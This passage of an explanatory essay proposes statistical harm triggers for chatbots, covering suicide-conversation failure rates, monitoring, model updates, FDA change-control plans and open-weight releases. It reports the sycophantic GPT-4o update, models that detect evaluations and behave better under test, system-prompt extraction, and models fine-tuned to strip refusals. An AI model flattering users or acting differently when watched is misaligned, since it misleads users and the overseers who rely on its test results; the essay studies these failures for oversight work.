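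The first step is realistic because OpenAI already sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. The third step comes last because it would deprive some people of a conversation that might have helped them.

### What to count

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for defining a harm precisely enough to count. An analyst specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The worked example is the number of conversations a year between US users and chatbots in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them.

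| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% |

The number of failures rose by two-thirds while the failure rate almost halved. A trigger based on the rate would have recorded an improvement, while one based on the total would have recorded a growing problem. The hypothetical trigger has a threshold for each, much as the wind-farm permits limit both the yearly rate and the total. At the baseline rate, the assistant fails about 560 times in four weeks. If use grew by 80 percent and the failure rate stayed the same, the total would cross its threshold.

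Mengesha and colleagues' totals are probably far too high because they took their failure rates from OpenAI's tests, which OpenAI says do not represent average use. The direction of change is also uncertain. When they allowed for errors in their estimates, the probability that exposure had risen while the failure rate fell was only 59 percent.

The choice of unit also affects the result. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The limit of one conversation per account per week prevents a few people who return every day from dominating the count, but it also gives a brief lapse the same weight as a conversation of several thousand messages, like those in some of the reported suicides. A company should investigate any death individually, whatever the rate.

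Counting failures per at-risk conversation, rather than per conversation, protects the baseline against some changes in who uses the assistant. If more suicidal people start using the hypothetical assistant, failures per million conversations will rise even if every answer is as good as before, but failures per at-risk conversation will not. A change in users is also one possible reason Anthropic found that potentially harmful conversations became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, though The Decoder reports that the company could not say why.

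### Why most of the flags are false

Unlike people searching for dead bats, software that searches for suicidal users often flags people who aren't suicidal. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, equivalent to the detection probability for carcasses. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it doesn't flag.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is a real case, and that the software has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. A million conversations then contain 100 real cases, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1 percent of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 1,000, so only about one flag in 12 marks a real case. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system by comparing it with medical tests for rare diseases, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when they are very accurate.

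Epidemiologists can correct for both kinds of error with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated share of real cases, $f$ is the share of conversations flagged, $Se$ is the sensitivity and $Sp$ is the specificity. In the example $f$ is 0.00109, so the estimate is 0.00009/0.899, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct.

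The formula works only if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. The table shows what happens if the company assumes 99.9 percent and is slightly wrong. Each row describes a million conversations with 100 real cases.

| True specificity | Flags | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 590 | −456 |
| 99.9% | 1,090 | 100 |
| 99.8% | 2,090 | 1,212 |

The corrected estimate is about twelve times too high if the specificity is really 99.8 percent, and negative if it is 99.95 percent. To keep this source of error within 20 percent of the true number of cases, the company would have to test the software on about 12 million conversations already known to be harmless. A new slang phrase or a popular song about suicide could then change the specificity again.

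### Reading a sample instead

The company can avoid the problem by having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations, which lets it estimate the number of real cases without knowing the software's specificity. If 8.3 percent of the sample are real cases, then about 8.3 percent of all 1,090 flags are too, which gives 90. If the specificity falls to 99.8 percent, the software produces 2,090 flags, but readers find that only 4.3 percent are real, so the estimate is still 90.

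The hypothetical assistant would produce about 10,900 flags a day, and reviewers would need to read about 1,200 of them to find 100 real cases. At five minutes each, that would take 100 hours a day. Clinicians would then judge the assistant's answers in the confirmed cases. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a small group at OpenAI could not keep up with the disturbing content it was supposed to review. Estimating a rate is more manageable than rescuing individuals because the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of users.

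Clinicians make errors too. In OpenAI's study, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Those were difficult conversations, but even a small error rate would distort this trigger. If the panel wrongly failed 2 percent of the good answers, the measured failure rate would double from 2 to about 4 percent, and the trigger would eventually fire without any real increase in failures. The definition of failure therefore has to be narrow enough for clinicians to agree on, and three of them should judge each doubtful answer. The company can also include old conversations with settled verdicts in the sample to check whether the panel's standards have drifted since the baseline.

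Reviewing flagged conversations reveals nothing about the real cases that the software missed. There are only 10 of these among nearly a million unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. The assistant may also fail more often in these cases. If a user only hints at a plan, the assistant may miss the hint for the same reason the software did. Suppose the assistant fails in 2 percent of the conversations that the software flags correctly but in 20 percent of those it misses. The overall failure rate is then 3.8 percent, which is above the threshold, but the measured rate is only 2 percent.

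One remedy is to search the stored conversations with a slower, more sensitive program. Sidhu and colleagues report that AI providers already combine real-time filters with such slower reviews. Suppose a looser setting flagged another 10,000 conversations per million and caught nine of the ten missed cases. Readers would have to read about 1,100 flagged conversations for each case found, which is too much work to do every day but feasible a few times a year.

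Another remedy is to plant test conversations, as wind farms plant carcasses. In October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. OpenAI's internal software may flag conversations without alerting a parent, so the test doesn't measure that software's detection probability, but an auditor could use the same method to estimate it.

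### Why not just check a dashboard every day?

A standard 95 percent confidence interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true rate, but only if someone calculates it once, at a time fixed in advance. A company that recalculates it every morning and acts the first time it looks bad is more likely to be misled. If the true rate never changes, checking a running total ten times has about a 19 percent chance of producing at least one interval that misses it. The chance rises to 32 percent after 50 checks and 37 percent after 100. Roughly half of these errors would make a safe product look dangerous. If the company instead calculates a separate interval from each day's data, the chance of at least one error in 30 days is 79 percent.

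A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that allows for this. With 95 percent probability, every interval in the series contains the true rate, however often anyone looks. The statistician Herbert Robbins described a simple version in 1970. Suppose reviewers have confirmed $n$ at-risk conversations so far and the assistant failed in $k$ of them. A possible true rate $p$ stays in the interval as long as

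$$(n+1)\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} > \alpha$$

Everything after $(n+1)$ is the probability of seeing exactly $k$ failures if $p$ is the true rate. The formula works for a reason that is easiest to see with a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets at fair odds that $p$ is wrong. If $p$ is right, the chance that the gambler ever reaches \$20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. Under a particular betting strategy, the gambler's money equals one divided by the left side of the formula. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the formula excludes $p$ when the gambler reaches \$20.

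The trigger fires when the whole interval lies above 3 percent. The table shows a run in which a new version fails in exactly 5 percent of at-risk conversations and reviewers confirm 100 a day.

| Day | Confirmed conversations | Failures | Lower end of standard interval | Lower end of confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 500 | 25 | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% | 2.8% |
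| 13 | 1,300 | 65 | 3.9% | 3.03% |

The sequential test fires on day 13, whereas the standard interval would have crossed 3 percent by day 5. That delay is a drawback, but the test would detect a severe failure much sooner. It would fire on day 1 if there were 11 failures among the first 100 conversations. A sequential test designed to detect a rise to 5 percent would fire on day 6, but it would probably never fire if the rate rose only to 3.5 percent.

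A test that has run for months also responds slowly to a change, because the good early results dilute the bad recent ones, so the hypothetical trigger starts a new test every week. If the rate jumped to 5 percent, a new test would begin within a week and typically fire about 13 days later. Even with 52 tests a year, an assistant that stayed at its 2 percent baseline would set off the trigger in fewer than 8 percent of years.

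### Choosing the numbers

Statistics cannot justify the 3 percent threshold. The assistant has about 1,000 at-risk conversations a day, so the company would tolerate up to 30 failures a day before it had to act, compared with 20 at the baseline. Someone could reasonably argue that the company should have to get failures below 20 a day. Publishing the threshold would at least let people debate this before the release.

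The 5 percent significance level is also debatable. The first step is easy to take and undo, so a false alarm would do little damage, and a company could accept more of them to respond sooner. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the trigger in the example would fire on day 10 instead of day 13.

Step 2 needs no sequential test because the company checks the result once, on a date fixed in advance. It also shifts the burden of proof, since a measured rate above 3 percent is enough to trigger it. If the true rate has returned to 2 percent, a review of 1,400 conversations has less than a 1 percent chance of measuring a rate above 3 percent.

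Lifting the restriction takes more evidence than imposing it. If a repaired version fails in 2 percent of at-risk conversations, reviewers need to read about 4,300 such conversations before the whole confidence sequence falls below 3 percent. If a fifth of users get the repaired version, the software would correctly flag about 180 of their at-risk conversations a day. The trial would then take about 24 days if reviewers read every conversation flagged in this group.

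### Could a company avoid the trigger or game it?

A company that measures harm can look worse than one that doesn't. Journalists and critics could quote OpenAI's figures, while Mengesha and colleagues note that Google had released no comparable figures for its chatbot, Gemini, by May 2026. Participants in NIST's workshops also said that companies lack incentives to report incidents. A trigger can remove some of the advantage of not measuring harm by treating missing data as a bad result. For example, step 1 could also apply in any week when reviewers confirm fewer than 500 at-risk conversations, unless the auditor agrees that there were too few to find. A voluntary trigger has no effect on companies that never adopt one.

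Rao and colleagues' participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are under pressure to improve it. The easiest way to pass this test would be to have the assistant recite a helpline number and end the conversation whenever a user mentioned death. The failure rate would fall, but many people would lose a conversation they needed. The clinicians should therefore also record how often the assistant abandons a user, and that rate should have its own threshold. A company could also redefine failure. OpenAI says that its definitions will evolve and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Improving a definition is reasonable, but the company should then apply the old and new versions to the same sample for a while, so everyone can see how much of any change is real.

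Publishing the details of a trigger might help people who want to misuse the system. This is a minor concern for a threshold about suicidal users, who are not trying to evade detection, but a much greater one for fraud, because knowing the detection rules would help a scammer avoid them. To reduce this risk, a company can publish the harm, the threshold and the response, and give the detection rules confidentially to an auditor. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the confidential part, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text.

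Someone could also set off the trigger on purpose. With about 1,000 at-risk conversations and 20 failures on a normal day, adding 32 fake conversations that each led the assistant to give a bad answer would raise the failure rate to 5 percent. Honest testers could do this by accident, since the Youth AI Safety Institute alone tried more than 4,000 prompts. The limit on conversations per account makes such an attack harder, and reviewers could exclude conversations that are clearly tests. But a company could use that exception to discard embarrassing cases, so the auditor should see every excluded conversation.

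### What would it miss or intrude on?

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer fully. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Under the hypothetical trigger, people would read conversations about suicide, which are among the most private a user could have. The daily sample is only about 1 conversation in 8,000, and the company could remove names and publish only totals. Unlinking a user's conversations would protect that user further, but it would also hide harm that builds up over months. If the company excludes people who opt out of review, the sample may no longer represent everyone. A company should tell users about the review, even though some will then say less.

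No one can write a trigger for an unforeseen harm, and data from AI cloud services suggest that automatic monitors often miss even expected failures. Chen and colleagues found that people reported 38.3 percent of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in its other cloud services. Only 14.5 percent of the serious AI incidents involved bad output, and users often had to report those. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since.

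A company should pair its triggers with an easy way for users, families and doctors to report harm, and commit to responding. For example, if 20 people report similar harm within a month and no trigger covers it, the company could have 14 days to publish its findings and either write a new trigger or explain why it won't. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI lacks a widely used system for recording near misses, which could reveal a new kind of failure before anyone is hurt.

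Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave better in tests than in real use. This is a good reason to base a trigger on real conversations. If reviewers choose their sample afterward, the model's behavior can't depend on which conversations they will read. The planted conversations are less reliable, because a model might detect that they are artificial, and the company would then overestimate how well its safeguards work.

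Testers can also study a different product from the one people use. Most outside evaluators connect to a model through a programming interface, without the instructions and filters used in the consumer app. The research lab Transluce got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study these differences, as part of an evaluation with more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly when the subject comes up in fiction or role-play. The hypothetical trigger would miss many of those conversations because it counts only users who explicitly describe a plan or intention.

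## What happens to a trigger when the model is updated?

A wind farm changes little over a 30-year permit, so the carcasses that searchers find in year 3 are still useful evidence in year 20. A hosted chatbot can change within weeks, and failures counted under the old version may be poor evidence about the new one.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, or about one every ten weeks. Companies that build products on someone else's model don't control when it is updated. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to adapt to vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before deploying them.

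### Can monitoring finish before the version is gone?

Suppose a trigger permits an average of two severe cases of harm a month, monitoring finds 30 percent of cases, and an update doubles the true rate to four a month. The provider will learn of 1.2 cases a month on average, so finding six will take about five months. If it updates the model every ten weeks, it will have released two more versions by then. Six cases would also be fairly weak evidence that the update had raised the rate above the limit, because a version that kept to the limit would produce at least six known cases in five months about 8 percent of the time.

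The table applies Dalthorp and Huso's short-term trigger to this example, with months instead of years and $\alpha' = 0.01$. It assumes the provider checks the count once, at the end of the version's life.

| Time the version is in use | Average known cases at the permitted rate | Average known cases at twice that rate | Known cases needed to fire | Chance of catching the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
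| 10 weeks | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5 | 15% |
| 5 months | 3 | 6 | 8 | 26% |
| 1 year | 7.2 | 14.4 | 15 | 47% |
| 2.5 years | 18 | 36 | 29 | 90% |

A provider that replaced its model every ten weeks would therefore miss most doublings of a rare harm, even if it followed its trigger exactly.

Common harms are easier. The hypothetical trigger for conversations about suicide, which uses a sequential test, would typically fire 13 days after the failure rate rose to 5 percent. But its three steps would take about six weeks to complete, and the company could easily release another update in that time, so the trigger needs a rule for what happens if it does.

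### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an update that made a chatbot worse concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

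OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

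The combined model also generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in a randomized comparison seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, and none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

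By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Afterward, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when other metrics looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had expected this one to be minor and had not told users beforehand.

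### Which trigger would have caught it?

A trigger based on user satisfaction would have made things worse, since users liked the update. OpenAI had a randomized control group, which ecologists often lack, but OpenAI measured the wrong outcome. The hypothetical trigger for suicide conversations would probably have been too slow. If the update had raised the failure rate to 5 percent, the trigger would have fired about a week after OpenAI finished restoring the old version.

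A test before release would have been more likely to detect the change. Evaluators could show both versions the same flawed plans and false beliefs and count how often each one endorses them. If the old version did so 10 percent of the time and the new one 15 percent, about 700 test conversations with each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A trigger could then hold back any update that did significantly worse than the version it would replace.

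Setting a trigger for sycophancy would have required someone to anticipate the problem, and OpenAI had already discussed the risk for some time. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those it wanted.

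A second trigger could have covered the testers' unease. For example, if two expert testers independently object to a model's behavior, the release could wait until someone has designed and run a test for their objection. This would delay some good updates. OpenAI's promise to act on such impressions is a step in this direction, but the company didn't say how many testers have to object or how strongly, so it would still have to decide that under the pressure of a planned release.

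### Carrying a trigger from one version to the next

The simplest remedy is to attach the trigger to the service instead of the version. All failures then count toward the same limit, and a provider can't reset the count by releasing an update. Nobody has to work out which part of the system caused the harm. According to Fortune, OpenAI blamed the training in the GPT-4o case, but a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions and found changes that could also have contributed.

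Good results from an old version can hide a bad update when the two are averaged together. If an assistant fails in 2 percent of at-risk conversations for five months and in 5 percent during the sixth, its six-month average is 2.5 percent, still below the hypothetical threshold of 3 percent.

A provider could instead carry the old evidence forward at a reduced weight. In the formula for the wind farm's short-term trigger, this means counting only a fraction $w$ of the old cases and of the old monitoring time:

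$$P(\lambda \mid X) \propto \lambda^{X_{\text{new}} + wX_{\text{old}} - 1/2}\; e^{-g\,(t_{\text{new}} + w\,t_{\text{old}})\,\lambda}$$

Here $X$ is the number of known cases under each version, $t$ is the number of months each has been in use, $\lambda$ is the true monthly rate and $g$ is the detection probability. If $w$ is 0, the provider ignores the old version, and if $w$ is 1, it treats the two versions as the same. The table shows the probability that the service is within its limit of two cases a month, assuming that $g$ is 0.3, the old version ran for six months and the new one has run for two months.

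| Known cases | Old evidence ignored | Half weight | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 under the old version, then 4 under the new one | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| 9 under the old version, then 2 under the new one | 21% | 3.4% | 0.7% |

In the first row, the old version was about as safe as the permit required, and the update seems to have made the service less safe. A trigger with $\alpha'$ at 0.05 fires only if the provider ignores the evidence from before the update. In the second row, the service had a problem before the update, and the new version has not been in use long enough to show whether the problem is gone. In this case, the trigger fires only if the provider counts the earlier evidence.

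No single weight works well in both situations, so it would be better to run two tests, one that ignores the old version and one that gives it full weight. With $\alpha'$ set to 0.025 for each test to limit combined false alarms, the pair catches both problems in the table. The provider also has to record which version produced each failure. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording changes made after release, and who approved them, so that investigators can trace the cause of an incident.

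A provider can also keep the old version running for a small random group of users as a control. Suppose 5 percent of the hypothetical assistant's users kept the old version, and reviewers read every conversation that the software flagged in this group, roughly 545 a day. After four weeks, the company would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2 percent to about 3.5 percent. The method is useless for rare harms, because an old version that caused two severe cases a month among all users would cause only one every ten months among 5 percent of them. A provider also shouldn't leave anyone on an old version that it knows to be dangerous.

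A second benefit of keeping the old version ready is that the provider can return to it. The first step of the hypothetical trigger sends at-risk conversations to the old version, so the provider should not retire it until its replacement has completed at least one full test.

A provider could also restart monitoring after every large change, with more frequent reviews in the first weeks. But someone has to decide which changes are large, and OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle. It would be safer to run a fixed set of test conversations on both versions and restart monitoring whenever the answers differ by more than an agreed amount. Any restriction already in force should stay in force after the restart, because otherwise a provider could escape it by releasing a new version.

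When the monitoring software changes, the provider should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, as it would with a new definition of failure. That would avoid the kind of confusion that the changed population model caused at Pinedale.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have gone further and let companies get approval for future updates before making them. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" approved along with the device. The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

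In a plan, the manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test the change and what results will be good enough, and assesses the benefits and risks. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier edition, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster, provided its accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The manufacturer can release a version that is 20 percent faster and equally accurate without a new application, but needs one for a version designed for a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

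Manufacturers don't have to submit a plan. For those that do, the December 2024 edition of the guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, warns that departing from the plan would generally put the device in breach of federal law, and that the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. A company that wants to change the plan itself generally has to apply again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August 2025 edition also explains when a change still requires a new application.

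The rules also offer some protection against a slow decline over many updates. The FDA advises manufacturers to compare each changed version with the unmodified device and to consider the combined effect of all planned changes. Another manufacturer seeking clearance because its device resembles an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the original company has since changed under its plan.

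Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a serious lung disease from chest scans, shows how a plan works in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares version 2 with the authorized version 1 on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
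| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease it identified) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (share of other patients it correctly ruled out) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure, and version 2 passed easily. It has not been shown to be better, since both ranges include zero. The margin was generous, because version 1 identified 34 of the 83 patients and a loss of 10 points would mean identifying about eight fewer. The manufacturer, IMVARIA, took part in the study, and the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show how well version 2 performs in hospitals today. Version 1 remains in use for patients who lack the lung measurements that version 2 needs.

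Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for only 43, or 5.4 percent. They could not say what was holding manufacturers back, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 22 plans for radiology devices in 2025.

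These counts are inconsistent, because 28 and 22 already add up to more than 43. One reason may be poor public records. For nine of the 34 devices with plans that they studied, the radiology researchers had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices. Still, by any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan.

More importantly, the radiology study found that the public summaries described no continuous monitoring of performance and no triggers for retraining the software if its performance declined. The full plans may include them, since FDA slides from January 2025 list a monitoring plan and triggers for evaluating performance among the recommended contents. But outsiders can't check, and a plan without such triggers doesn't oblige the company to act if the version in use starts harming patients.

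Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, point out that neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements or thresholds should lead to an update or a rollback. Their software decides separately whether to release a new version and whether the current version is still safe. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One retrained version identified 70.2 percent of cases, above the fixed minimum of 66 percent. But that was 2.1 points below the original's 72.3 percent, and the software allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so it referred the new version to clinicians.

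In another test, with deliberately corrupted data, both the new version and the current one failed. A trigger has to cover this case, because neither updating nor waiting will help. The hypothetical suicide trigger covers it in its third step, when the assistant gives at-risk users only a fixed message. Afdideh and colleagues chose their thresholds for illustration and created most of the failures themselves, so their results show that the rules work as designed but not how well they would protect patients.

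The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. A provider doesn't need a new assessment for a change it described in the original one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be.

Such a plan would be hard to write for a general-purpose chatbot. A diagnostic device has one intended use, its output can be checked against a right answer, and the FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes in the plan. A change to a chatbot's personality can affect conversations about anything from cooking to suicide. The FDA's guidance covers generative AI but makes no specific recommendations for it. OpenAI's April 2025 update might well have passed under an approved plan if the plan had relied on the same tests.

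A provider could use a plan for narrow changes, such as new wording in the instructions or a stricter filter. The plan would list the harms to test for and the largest acceptable increase in each, measured against a fixed version. Any other change would need a fuller review and a slower release.

### Faster repairs and more experiments

Frequent updates also make harm easier to correct. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions in one night and replaced the model within days, far faster than anyone responded at Pinedale. But a hurried repair is itself an update and may cause new problems. It also leaves less time to gather evidence about the version it replaces. OpenAI published no estimate of how many people the sycophantic version had harmed.

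Each release can also serve as an experiment. A provider that updates its model every ten weeks could run about five randomized trials a year, each with written predictions, while the duck managers get one count a year.

The main obstacle is that a release usually combines many changes. A trial of the whole update can show that it increased a harm, but not which change was responsible. OpenAI could say only that each of its changes might have contributed. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions, some of which would need separate training. A provider could more easily prepare one extra version without the change it has most reason to worry about, such as a reward based on users' approval.

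## What if the harm spreads faster than the response, or cannot be recalled?

A provider can repair a hosted model within days, but a popular chatbot can harm many people in that time. If the number of users stays steady, the harm done before a trigger's action takes effect is

$$\text{harm before action} = U \times r \times t$$

where $U$ is the number of weekly users, $r$ is the number of cases per user-week (one person using the service for one week) and $t$ is the response lag in weeks, counted from the start of the harm.

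Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and causes one severe case per million user-weeks. That is 1,200 cases a week.

| Response lag | Example of a similar lag | Cases before action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | – | 170 |
| 5 days | The sycophantic GPT-4o update | 860 |
| 2 weeks | The hypothetical suicide trigger, from a jump in failures to its first step | 2,400 |
| 1 year | The Bureau of Land Management's first response at Pinedale | 63,000 |

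If a wind farm kills two bats a year and its operator takes a year to respond, two bats die during the delay. The chatbot's provider could respond 25 times faster and still have more than a thousand times as many cases before it responds.

Most of a provider's delay is usually the time it takes to notice the problem. If detection takes 13 days and restoring the old version takes one, an instant rollback would prevent about 170 cases, while detecting the problem in half the time would prevent about 1,100. A fast shutdown, such as OpenAI's system for halting its research models within 35 seconds, helps only after a monitor has flagged a problem.

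### How much can a staged release rule out?

A provider can also reduce $U$ by starting with a small group of users. If nobody in the group comes to harm, the provider can calculate the highest rate that is still plausible. As with the physician who finds no errors among 100 patients, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ user-weeks is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound of about

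$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The provider needs 3 million user-weeks without a case to show that the rate is below one per million. With 100,000 users, that takes 30 weeks, about three times OpenAI's average interval between major GPT-4o updates. With 1.2 billion users, it would take 25 minutes, but everyone would already be exposed.

Increasing the number of users in steps is a reasonable compromise. In this example, each stage lasts three weeks.

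| Users in the stage | User-weeks so far | Upper bound on the rate if there are no cases | Weekly cases at that rate among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 per million | 12,000 |
| 1 million | 3.3 million | 0.9 per million | 1,100 |
| 10 million | 33.3 million | 0.09 per million | 110 |

If the true rate is one per million, the provider has a 26 percent chance of seeing a case in the first stage and a 96 percent chance by the end of the second. On average, about three people would have been harmed by then, compared with 1,200 in the first week of a full release. But as with the salmon farms, the plan has to make each increase depend on the results.

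These figures assume that the provider learns of every case. If it learns of 30 percent, it needs 10 million user-weeks to reach the same bound, or almost two years with 100,000 users.

Even a trial with more users could miss some harms. A criminal gang has good reason to behave well during a trial and wait for the full release. Some harms build up over years, and others depend on how many people use the same system. Kolt and colleagues use the example of a flaw in a popular stock-trading tool to argue that regulators may have to act before any losses appear. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, when the evidence is weakest, and may no longer help by the time the evidence is complete.

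### When the weights are public

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which the company could withdraw, with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which it can't. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. For an open-weight model, the response lag has no upper limit, and harm can continue for as long as people use the copies.

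The developer also can't count the people exposed. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. But automated tests may download the same model repeatedly, while a company can download it once and serve it to millions of customers. Neither $U$ nor $r$ is known, so nobody can calculate the rate that a harm trigger would need.

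People also change the copies. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 21 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face were of versions that someone had fine-tuned, or trained further on chosen examples. Some of these changes remove safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately weakened their refusal of harmful requests. After a tool automated this process in late 2025, the number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Other people had repackaged the 3,471 models 8,164 times, an average of 2.4 copies each, mostly to make them run on ordinary computers.

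Deleting the original leaves the repackaged copies available, because they belong to other accounts and some are on other websites. But the same counts suggest that websites could slow the spread. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using such models, 43 percent mentioned a single download service, Ollama. The number of new applications tracked ease of installation more closely than the number of models. If a few popular sites refused to host the most dangerous versions, casual users would probably find fewer of them, although determined users would keep their copies.

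These figures measure availability, not harm. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the files and classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

Releasing a safer successor doesn't solve the problem either. The company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2.0, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that people who make sexual images of others without their consent have mainly used the 1.x versions. The filtering seems to have made the new model less useful for abuse, which gave abusers a reason to keep using the old one.

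### What can a developer still do?

After release, a developer can stop distributing the model, ask websites to remove copies and warn those best placed to defend against it, such as companies whose software it can attack. The developer can also help investigators trace copies. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks hidden in a model's parameters and statistical tests that show whether one model descends from another. These methods can reveal where a harmful model came from, but they don't stop anyone from running it.

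Even if a developer cannot recall a model, a trigger could restrict its next release. For example, the developer could commit in advance to keeping its next model hosted if investigators trace a serious attack to the current one.

For the current model, the trigger has to take effect before the weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes options between a fully closed model and a fully open one, including letting users fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's computers. A developer could offer this kind of access for several months, see what people try to do with the model, and publish the weights only if the results meet a standard it set beforehand.

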